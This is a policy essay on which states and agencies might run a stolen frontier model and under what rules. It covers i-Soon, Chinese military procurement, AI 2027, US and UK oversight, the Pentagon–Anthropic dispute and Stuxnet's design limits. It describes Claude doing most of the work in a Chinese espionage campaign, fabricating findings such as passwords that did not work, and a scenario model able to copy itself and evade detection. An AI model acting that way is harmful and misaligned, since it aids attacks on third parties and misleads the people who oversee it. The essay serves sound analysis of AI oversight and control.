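No leaked file shows who in China would order the theft of a frontier model, or who would receive it. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, is an obvious candidate to carry out the theft. It publishes nothing about its AI chips or how it tests models, but more is known about the companies it hires.

In February 2024, someone posted online hundreds of internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. They included contracts, sales brochures and chat logs in which employees complained about their pay. The company's customers included the Ministry of State Security, the police and the armed forces. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. The prosecutors alleged that the company billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and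 that it sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer.

Nobody has accused i-Soon of stealing or running a frontier model. But a contractor that worked this way could steal weights without an order, then keep them on its own servers while it looked for a buyer. It would earn its money from successful break-ins, so it would have little reason to pay for tests of whether the model might act against its operators unless a customer asked for them. It probably wouldn't employ anyone who knew how to run such tests. It might also fail to keep the weights secure, since i-Soon's own chat logs leaked onto the internet.

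We can learn almost nothing about a hacking contractor like this from the public record of Chinese AI developers. Tencent and Z.ai sell models to the public, and customers, regulators and foreign governments read what they publish about safety. The contractor sells to a few agencies that want discretion, and it has no public product that a safety scandal could ruin.

### A Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude

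Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a rare account of how state-sponsored hackers use a capable model. The hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group (Fortune, 2025).

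The group used accounts on Anthropic's service, so it did not have to run a model itself. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided whether to move from scouting to attack, use stolen passwords and take data out. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

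These hackers evidently wanted control over the steps that mattered most to their mission. But they spent only a few minutes checking several hours of work, and their approvals protected the operation rather than anyone outside it. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results carefully. Like safety researchers, they would have liked a more honest model, but their reason was to get usable intelligence.

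Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams after collecting what it wanted. As in the Soviet system, people other than the intruders would apparently use the results too.

The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had published no technical data that would let others investigate, and asked why Chinese hackers who wanted secrecy would use Claude when they had plenty of Chinese models. The complaint is fair, and it means the percentages rest on Anthropic's word. One plausible answer to the question is that Claude was better at the work, which would mean the group valued capability more than secrecy. Another is that the group was a contractor without access to anything better the government had.

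Other states' hackers also seem to have chosen Claude. The suspected Russian espionage group that rebuilt its malware with AI relied on it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists further cases tied to Iran and Yemen. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the methods it had seen in the Chinese campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. But Anthropic can see only the attackers who use Claude, so a group that ran a stolen model on its own machines would not appear in these reports.

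Such a group would also be much harder to stop. Over ten days in September 2025, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned the accounts it found and warned victims. If the hackers had used a stolen copy, no outside company would have been watching them.

### The armed forces

The Chinese army seems to get its language models from companies. Just Security cites the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, which found dozens of army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which analysed nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contracts and found that China's policy of military-civil fusion creates regular routes from commercial laboratories into military and intelligence use.

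The contracts don't prove that DeepSeek itself works for the army, since any supplier can build a military system on the company's open-weight models. But American officials have alleged that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations.

If the army received stolen weights, it would probably give them to the suppliers that already adapt DeepSeek's models for it. Procurement notices list what the army buys but contain little about how anyone tests those purchases. Officers have a strong reason to want a model that follows orders, since a malfunction could kill their own soldiers. But they might care very little about whether the model would help design a weapon, because they could want to use it for that purpose.

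### State laboratories and private developers

State laboratories such as Shanghai AI Lab have better access to people who study dangerous models. Some also have substantial computing power. In 2021, Huawei used 2,048 of its own AI chips at the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory to train a language model with up to 200 billion parameters.

Private developers have more recent experience of training large models and serving them to millions of users, and the government could probably make them take part. Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request from the party. A 2017 law requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". Remler takes a hawkish view of Chinese AI, but he concedes that practical friction slows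 the military's adoption of commercial technology. A company that could not refuse might still comply slowly or send its less valuable engineers.

A company with a good public safety record could still run a stolen model. Z.ai showed some caution in delaying GLM-5.3, but the US Commerce Department had restricted its access to American technology in January 2025, alleging that its AI work helped modernise China's military. The company could be fairly careful with the models it releases and less careful in a secret project with different staff and a different customer.

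Which of these organisations received the model would depend largely on what the state wanted it for. If the weights took up three terabytes, they would fit on three ordinary servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips holding 141 gigabytes apiece, with a little room to spare. A contractor could afford that, and it would be enough for a small team of hackers. Speeding up AI research could take thousands of copies working at once, and only a large developer or a national programme would have enough chips for that.

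Secrecy would also limit which chips the thief could use. According to Just Security, Chinese laboratories have used foreign cloud services and computing clusters in Southeast Asia to get around American export controls. Running a stolen model on rented machines abroad would risk exposing the theft, so the state would probably keep it inside China, where it has fewer good chips.

The table shows how the four kinds of operator would probably differ. These are inferences from what each organisation does now, because none is known to have run a stolen frontier model.

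| Operator | Main use | Effect of secrecy | Access to safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence contractor | Breaking into foreign networks | Only the customer might hear of an accident | Probably none |
| Armed forces | Planning, intelligence analysis and weapons | Isolated networks, with few outside checks | Some, mostly through suppliers and military universities |
| State laboratory | AI research | Managers might exclude staff who publish or work with foreigners | Good, if managers let them in |
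| Private developer | Catching up with American rivals | A small team would hide the model from customers and perhaps regulators | Some, but the safety team might not know about the model |

### Russia, North Korea and Iran

Other states have good hackers but would find it harder to make full use of a frontier model. Russia is the best placed of the three. Sberbank and Yandex have trained their own language models, so it has engineers who could serve a stolen one. Banerjee thinks a shortage of chips would stop a state thief from selling access, but the shortage matters less here because Russian intelligence could run just a few copies for espionage. The agencies that already use Claude for espionage would be the most likely to receive the stolen model.

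North Korea is skilled at digital theft but poorly equipped to use a stolen frontier model. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. But the country has no known developer of frontier models, and sanctions stop it from buying advanced chips openly, though it could probably smuggle in enough to run a model on a small scale. Iran has capable computer scientists at its universities and a longer record of public AI research, but sanctions restrict its chip supply too.

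Either country might do better to sell the weights. Banerjee suggests that another state could pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, though he doubts the weights would be worth that much. He assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy them. A model stolen by North Korea might therefore end up in China, with an operator who had no part in the theft and may have no reliable information about how the developer tested it.

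### How *AI 2027* imagines a theft

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, is the most detailed published forecast of what a state would do with stolen weights. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the scenario, Chinese spies and military hackers steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027, but DeepCent runs it. By then, the Chinese government has begun to merge the country's best AI researchers into a collective led by DeepCent and has built a huge data centre for them at a nuclear power station.

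DeepCent uses the model to speed up its own AI research. The data centre has no connections to outside networks, and its staff work in separate compartments. These are good conditions for containing a model, but in the story China imposes them to keep out American cyberattacks.

By August, DeepCent has tested and deployed the stolen model, Agent-2, and given it further training. The forecasters describe OpenBrain's safety tests at length but do not explain what DeepCent tested for. This omission matters because OpenBrain had found that Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. DeepCent would also be in a hurry, since a shortage of computing power leaves it working at half OpenBrain's pace.

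Russia tries to steal the same model and fails. Its spies do get research secrets from American companies, but these are of little use because Russia has no notable AI project of its own.

The forecasters presented all this as a rough guess and said their uncertainty grew substantially for events after 2026. Some of it already looks wrong. In the scenario, China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, but late that year DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were still separate companies releasing competing models. The division of labour is more plausible. As in the Soviet Union, an intelligence service steals and an industrial organisation uses the results.

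### Would secrecy keep safety researchers out?

*AI 2027* also describes how secrecy could make a project less safe, using an American example. After the theft, the Defense Department requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees who sympathise with AI safety. Officials fear that the safety sympathisers might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI Security Institute no longer learns what the company is building.

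A Chinese project would face a similar problem. Researchers who are good at finding dangerous behaviour in models tend to publish, attend international conferences and work with foreign colleagues, which would worry a security officer. Even the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab relied on British government software for its tests. An intelligence agency might not trust these researchers to keep secret that it had stolen a model from an American company.

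Secrecy also prevents outside testing. British testers found a problem with Kimi K3, but nobody could send them a stolen model. Teams inside the same government might not tell each other about accidents either. The Pentagon's 1985 paper named "excessive secrecy" as one reason Soviet industry kept falling behind and depending on Western technology. Secrecy that slows the spread of useful discoveries probably slows the spread of warnings too.

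On the other hand, whoever runs a stolen model has good reason to keep it on an isolated network with few users. That would protect against several kinds of accident that can happen with public services. Strangers could not trick the model into harmful behaviour, and the model would have no connection through which to copy itself to the internet.

How much this helps depends on what the model is used for. A laboratory that wanted a stolen model for AI research could keep it isolated and still get most of the benefit, but an agency that wanted it for hacking would eventually have to connect it to other people's networks.

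## What rules bind militaries and intelligence agencies that use AI?

An army or spy agency that received stolen weights would run them under its own government's rules for military and intelligence AI, and the civilian rules for companies such as OpenAI or Z.ai mostly wouldn't apply. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump wrote that America's competitors use military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The memorandum gives no evidence for this claim.

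The table compares what was in force in late 2026, as far as the public record shows.

| State | Public rule | Testing before use | Who checks | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09, under revision | Required | Senior Pentagon officials, the testing office, Congress | Possible for senior review in urgent cases |
| United States, other national security AI | NSPM-11, with a classified annex | Required, but the methods may be secret | Mostly the agencies themselves, and Congress | None published for testing |
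| United Kingdom | JSP 936 for defence; an ethics paper for GCHQ | Required in defence; GCHQ has published no such rule | The defence ministry; an independent commissioner for surveillance powers | The ministry controls its own directive |
| China | Summaries of military testing regulations; no known public rule specific to AI | Required for equipment | The armed forces | Not public |
| Russia | A defence ministry concept | A general aim | The defence ministry | Not public |

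### From Biden's framework to Trump's memorandum

In October 2024 President Biden signed NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI. Its companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), banned some uses, such as taking people out of the decisions that start or end a nuclear war. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it.

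An agency could get an annual waiver from these minimum practices, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, it had to argue that following them would increase risks to safety, privacy or civil liberties, or would interfere with its work. The last ground is broad enough that almost any urgent programme could have claimed it.

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum tells agencies little about how to protect people's rights.

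The new memorandum is stronger on safety than that criticism might suggest. It requires agencies to test every AI system they adopt, whereas Biden's minimum practices covered only certain uses. Agencies must also ensure that each system is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Trump defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed, which is close to what researchers mean by preventing loss of control. The only waivers in the public text let an agency continue contracts for up to a year with a company that has repeatedly broken the new policy.

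But the testing duty takes up one sentence, and Trump left the details to later documents. Officials had until 3 September to write a governance policy and a classified annex, and until 3 October to submit standard testing methods, which they may publish "where appropriate". The detailed rules, including any waivers from testing, could therefore be secret. Biden's waiver clause was generous, but it was public, so outsiders could criticise it.

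The new policy also changes who does the testing. Under Biden, AI companies could submit frontier models to NIST, a civilian agency, for testing before the government used them. According to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Trump's approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a contract term. This may well produce more relevant tests, since soldiers and spies know how they will use a model. It also means an agency under orders to adopt models "without delay" helps decide whether they are ready.

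### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rule for weapons is older and more specific. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the quoted phrase has never had a clear definition.

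Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before the military fields them, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. A race could easily create such a need. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some American defence leaders think the country may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

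Outsiders don't know how often the Pentagon has approved, refused or waived anything under the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and review it every year thereafter. The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast, but they also give each defence secretary a regular chance to loosen the rule. Within a week of the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force (Gallego 2026).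 There was no public sign during the autumn that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 text was probably still in force.

Even a strict version of the directive would do little to restrict the most likely uses of a stolen model. It excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an agency that used the model to break into foreign networks. It also would not cover a laboratory that used the model for AI research.

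Congress may write some of these requirements into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would legally require the Pentagon's review process. Liang reports that the draft would require ways for operators to intervene in a weapon's actions or shut it down, and would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also set up a repository of system failures and near misses, which would help fill one of the biggest gaps in outsiders' knowledge. The House version was vaguer and left more decisions to the Pentagon.

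The draft's prospects were uncertain in the summer, but its main Democratic author, Jack Reed, has since gained influence. He co-wrote the bill from which the committee took most of the draft. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, he was in line to chair the committee from January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports.

### Who checks the Pentagon's AI?

The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently oversees the armed services' weapons tests and reports to Congress on whether the weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Liang writes that the administration's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would give it more to do.

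The Pentagon's testing office already covered few of the fastest projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the testing office in the first half of 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the testing office was overseeing 15 of about 110 active programmes in one fast-track scheme. It had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of that scheme.

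The Pentagon set out six principles for responsible AI in a 2021 memo, and one of them encourages monitoring. GAO's second audit, published in October, is the best available evidence on how the department follows them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the department's count of 378 uses of AI in February 2026. GAO sent a survey to officials working on ten projects, including tools that identify targets.

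Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four officials told GAO that their projects' requirements did not align with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO reviewed only ten of 378 projects, some of them at an early stage, so these numbers can't give a failure rate for the whole department. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, stressed that the principles came in a memo rather than a binding instruction.

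Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI division, which is responsible for the principles, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon had also not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI, and its working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. That gap began in Biden's last months, so the neglect isn't purely a result of Trump's policies.

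The Pentagon tightened at least one rule on 8 September 2026, when it began requiring its developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and put it through the same sort of review and security testing as code written by people. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This instruction is binding on developers and is a sensible precaution against a model that makes mistakes or inserts something harmful.

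### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon answered that private vendors can't dictate how it lawfully uses technology it has acquired.

On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Military contractors would have had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which sued in California and Washington.

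Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and permanently blocked it on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and called the measures "illegal and baseless". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* notes one of the contradictions she identified: days before declaring the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply its technology.

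Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, when a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could label it a supply chain risk under a different rule. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused authorised work. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it on defence work, but the rest of the government can still buy it (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic was considering a further challenge.

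The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected governments should decide how armies use AI, and that a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for law. Anthropic's two limits did not concern testing, so the dispute is not evidence that the Pentagon skips tests. In CFR's view, the memorandum that Trump signed in June does not settle whether the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful.

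The dispute does matter for the baseline, because the Pentagon wants the models it buys to be almost as free of the developer's restrictions and control as a stolen copy would be. Under Trump's memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable a model they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Lin found that Anthropic already had no backdoor access to models running on national security systems. An army has good reasons not to let a supplier switch off its tools in wartime. But if one of these models began acting against its operators' intentions, its developer might be no more able to stop it than to stop a copy stolen by a foreign state.

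The government also had trouble giving up Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran while calling Anthropic a security risk. An agency that depends this heavily on a model would struggle to withdraw it quickly after a safety problem, even if its rules required it to.

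### Britain and the European exemptions

Britain's defence ministry published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It applies to AI across the armed forces, including software that isn't used in weapons. Project teams must assess ethical and safety risks, test systems throughout their life and name a senior person responsible for AI. The directive is internal policy, so the ministry can revise it without asking Parliament. The ministry has published little about how well its teams comply.

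The rules for British intelligence agencies cover AI in less detail but provide stronger outside oversight. In a February 2021 paper on AI ethics, GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, promised to use AI fairly and accountably and to keep people responsible for decisions. The paper is a statement of intent and requires no tests.

Britain's binding law is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which covers interception, hacking and bulk data. A minister and an independent judicial commissioner must both approve the most intrusive warrants, and a tribunal hears complaints. GCHQ would probably need legal authorisation to hack a Chinese laboratory and copy a model's weights, and somebody would have to judge whether the intrusion was proportionate. But the Act would not require GCHQ to test the model for dangerous behaviour before running it.

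The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it, so a private contractor building a model only for an army is also exempt. If the contractor also sold the system to hospitals, the Act would apply to that use.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has similar gaps. It does not cover national defence. A country that joins need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The first signatories included the EU, Britain and the United States.

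European armies are still subject to the laws of war and to national rules. NATO's members also agreed in 2021 on principles for military AI, including that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But no European regulator could inspect a military model the way the EU's AI Office can question a civilian developer.

### China and Russia

China's generative AI rules exempt its security services indirectly. The rules cover only services offered to the public, so they would not apply to a model that the army or the Ministry of State Security used internally. The ministry has published no AI rules of its own.

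In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. China urged countries to keep weapons under human control, to develop military AI cautiously and not to use it to seek absolute military advantage. These recommendations are addressed to all countries, and none gives the Chinese army a specific duty that an outsider could check.

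China's army has binding rules on testing military equipment. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, brought new regulations into force in February 2022. State media said that equipment is first tested for performance, then tried in realistic combat conditions, then assessed in service. This is closer to American practice than you would expect from Trump's remark about rivals. But the full text of the regulations does not seem to be public, and it isn't clear whether a language model that analyses intelligence counts as equipment.

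No outside body is known to check whether the army follows these regulations, and there is reason to doubt the officials in charge. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, who ran the army's equipment department from 2017 to 2022, for taking and giving bribes. The public accusations did not establish that he had falsified tests, but suppliers who can bribe officials to win contracts might also be able to bribe them for favourable test results.

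Russia has published less. Its defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in weapons in 2022 and described it to a UN expert group the following year. The concept includes general principles such as safety and human responsibility, but no public procedure for testing a model or stopping its deployment. Russia also opposes new international rules. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia voting against.

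### What states have promised each other

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Xi's agreement was new, and his government rarely discusses its nuclear procedures. The statement has no means of verification and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response.

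Broader declarations have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not. Russia endorsed none of the three texts.

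The United States had also sponsored a Political Declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. Governments that join commit to testing military AI thoroughly and to being able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. China and Russia have not joined. Biden's framework ordered that American military AI "shall adhere" to the declaration. Trump removed that order when he rescinded the framework, but he has not publicly withdrawn the United States from the declaration.

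Measured by signatures alone, the American and Chinese positions were closer in 2026 than in 2024, because the United States had moved towards China's.

### Do written rules predict practice?

Written rules are only a weak guide to what the Pentagon does. GAO found projects that had not followed the department's principles, and an oversight division with most of its posts empty. But because the Pentagon had published its principles and a list of tasks, auditors could count what it had left undone. Nobody could do the same audit in China from public documents, so we can't conclude that the Chinese army tests its AI less than the Pentagon does, or that it tests it just as much.

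Surveillance offers more evidence because American and British agencies have conducted it under detailed rules for years. In 2023 the American government released a court opinion showing that the FBI had improperly searched a foreign intelligence database more than 278,000 times. By then the FBI had changed its systems and training under pressure from its overseers, and its searches for information about Americans had fallen from roughly 3 million in 2021 to about 120,000 in 2022. The written rules had not prevented the abuse, but oversight seems to have reduced it. Few comparable corrections of Chinese or Russian intelligence agencies have become public.

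This is the best argument that a frontier model would be safer with a Western agency. It depends on the overseers being independent and well staffed, so the cuts at the Pentagon's testing office are more worrying than any change to a directive's wording. The overseers must also know what to look for. Judges and inspectors have long experience with privacy violations, but very few could tell whether an agency had properly tested a model for loss of control.

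Overseers also have to know that a programme exists. In January 2023 Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully held people's data for several years. Senior officials had known of serious problems with how the service stored and deleted data, but MI5 did not tell the independent commissioner until 2019. In the meantime, ministers and judges kept approving its warrants, assuming it was following the rules.

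## What does Stuxnet show about Western agencies' care?

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. The United States and Israel almost certainly built it, and it damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Outsiders rarely learn what Western agencies do in a secret programme, whatever their written rules say. In this case they did, because the worm spread around the world and security companies analysed its code.

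The evidence for who built Stuxnet comes mostly from journalists. David Sanger's New York Times report *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) relies on unnamed participants in a programme code-named Olympic Games. They told him that the programme began in 2006, under President Bush, and that the NSA and a secret Israeli unit wrote the worm. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) noted that the Washington Post also attributed the worm to American and Israeli experts that month. When Sanger wrote, the American government had never admitted using a cyberweapon.

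Stuxnet's code can't establish who wrote it. It contains a number that could be the date on which Iran executed a prominent Jewish businessman in 1979. But the security company Symantec warned in its *Stuxnet Dossier* against reading much into this, since attackers would naturally want to implicate somebody else.

### Limits in the code

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The best-known version of Stuxnet broke them by changing that speed, and Symantec's analysis shows that Stuxnet's builders defined the target narrowly.

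The worm copied itself onto ordinary Windows computers and looked for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. If it found a controller, it checked the model and looked for at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, from two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. It then monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz before raising them to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it slowed them almost to a stop, then repeated the sequence. At a cement works with the same Siemens software, the worm would have infected the computers, but the machinery would have failed the checks.

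The builders also limited how the worm spread. The worm deleted itself from a USB stick after the stick had infected three computers, and it was set to stop infecting new machines on 24 June 2012.

These limits protected bystanders, but they also protected the operation, because a worm on fewer computers is harder to discover. Limiting the damage at Natanz protected the operation too. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a technical analysis, the industrial security specialist Langner (2013) argued that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually. Iran had thousands of spares, so mass destruction would have gained little, and Iranian engineers would easily have found the cause. The Russian hackers who tested their malware against security products were similarly careful to protect their operation.

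The attackers took less care over the people inside the plant. Symantec found that during an attack the worm suspended code that a controller might need for an emergency shutdown, so operators who noticed a problem might have been unable to stop the machines safely. The centrifuges held uranium hexafluoride, a gas that is toxic if it leaks. But Langner pointed out that this version left alone a separate protection system, which could still isolate broken centrifuges.

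### What the builders tested

Sanger's sources described extensive testing. Libya had given up its nuclear programme in 2003 and handed over centrifuges from the same Pakistani network that had supplied Iran. Officials borrowed some of these centrifuges from a weapons laboratory in Tennessee and used them to build a replica of Natanz. They split the tests among several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear staff would not figure out their purpose. The worm lay hidden in the computers for days or weeks, then changed the speed of the centrifuges so suddenly that they broke apart.

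The code fits this account. Langner inferred, without documents, that it was far too complex to have worked without tests on real centrifuges filled with uranium gas. Symantec concluded that the attackers must have set up a copy of the plant's control equipment, and estimated that five to ten core developers needed about six months.

The tests that Sanger describes measured whether the worm would break centrifuges, so they wouldn't have shown what it would do on other people's equipment, where it had at least one fault. The later versions contained a dormant routine that wrote parts of itself onto any controller of a certain Siemens model when an engineer updated the controller from an infected computer. This routine didn't check for the right frequency converters. Symantec found that the routine could not run properly, but if the controller held a data block with a particular number, the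 worm would change three values in that block and might corrupt the controller.

Symantec at first thought the routine was unfinished. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, described an older version of the worm in which the routine was complete and closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. The builders had apparently changed their method of attack and left the old one in the code. Nobody has publicly reported that the leftover code damaged a controller, but a team worried about bystanders would probably have removed it.

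### How far it spread

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. About 60% were in Iran, so the worm had infected roughly 40,000 bystanders' computers in more than 150 other countries. The true number was probably higher, since Symantec could count only computers that contacted the attackers' servers.

A researcher from the security company ESET wrote in SecurityWeek that Stuxnet caused a tiny number of infections compared with Conficker, an ordinary worm of the period.

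There are two accounts of how Stuxnet got out. Sanger's sources said the worm was never supposed to leave Natanz, but a coding error let it spread to an engineer's computer while the computer was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later went online, the worm did not detect that it had left the plant and began copying itself around the world.

Langner wrote that this "cannot be true". An infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the part that infects computers, so the worm could not have spread from the controller to the engineer's computer.

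Symantec found better evidence in the worm itself, because each copy kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used 3,280 samples to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet Patient Zero*, based on more than 2,000 files, reports that all five worked in industrial control systems. Threatpost's *Stuxnet’s First Five Victims Provided Path to Natanz* identifies one of them as Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan that Kaspersky considered the source of the widest spread.

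The attackers seem to have infected these companies so that their staff would carry the worm into Natanz. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, points out that the 2009 version infected its first computer within hours of being created, which almost rules out a USB stick as the source of that infection. The worm could spread from the five companies to their other customers, and then to those customers' contractors. Langner thought it then crossed continents through remote connections between company networks.

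The second account is much more convincing. Sanger's sources seem to have been wrong about another important date. They told him the worm knocked out nearly 1,000 centrifuges a few weeks after its discovery in the summer of 2010. But the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, dated the replacement of about 1,000 centrifuges to late 2009 or early 2010. According to Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World’s First Digital Weapon*, international inspectors were already seeing unprecedented failures in January 2010.

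If the worm escaped through contractors, its builders were less clumsy than Sanger's sources suggested, but more willing to infect bystanders. The worm sent the names and addresses of infected computers back to the attackers, which Langner took as a sign that they expected it to spread to bystanders and accepted this. Symantec called the outside infections unintentional in one passage, but wrote in another that the attackers may have considered them necessary.

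### Why the limits became weaker

The worm became more aggressive over time.

| Version | How it spread | When it would stop spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, in circulation by November 2007 | In infected Siemens project files that people shared or carried on USB sticks | 4 July 2009 |
| June 2009 | Also by itself over local networks and from USB sticks | 24 June 2012 |
| March and April 2010 | Also from a USB stick as soon as someone viewed its contents | 24 June 2012 |

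McDonald and colleagues suggest that version 0.5 had not fully achieved what the attackers wanted. Langner thinks the attackers had also lost their original way into the plant, perhaps because they could no longer reach the people who had been bringing the worm in. A worm that spread on its own solved that problem, but it also reached many more computers. One infection with the March 2010 version led to 69% of the 12,000 infections that Symantec traced.

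Langner also speculates that new people had taken over the programme and cared less about being discovered, or even saw some benefit in showing the world what American cyberweapons could do. No direct evidence supports this. The same facts fit a simpler explanation, that the attackers relaxed their limits because a careful version hadn't done enough.

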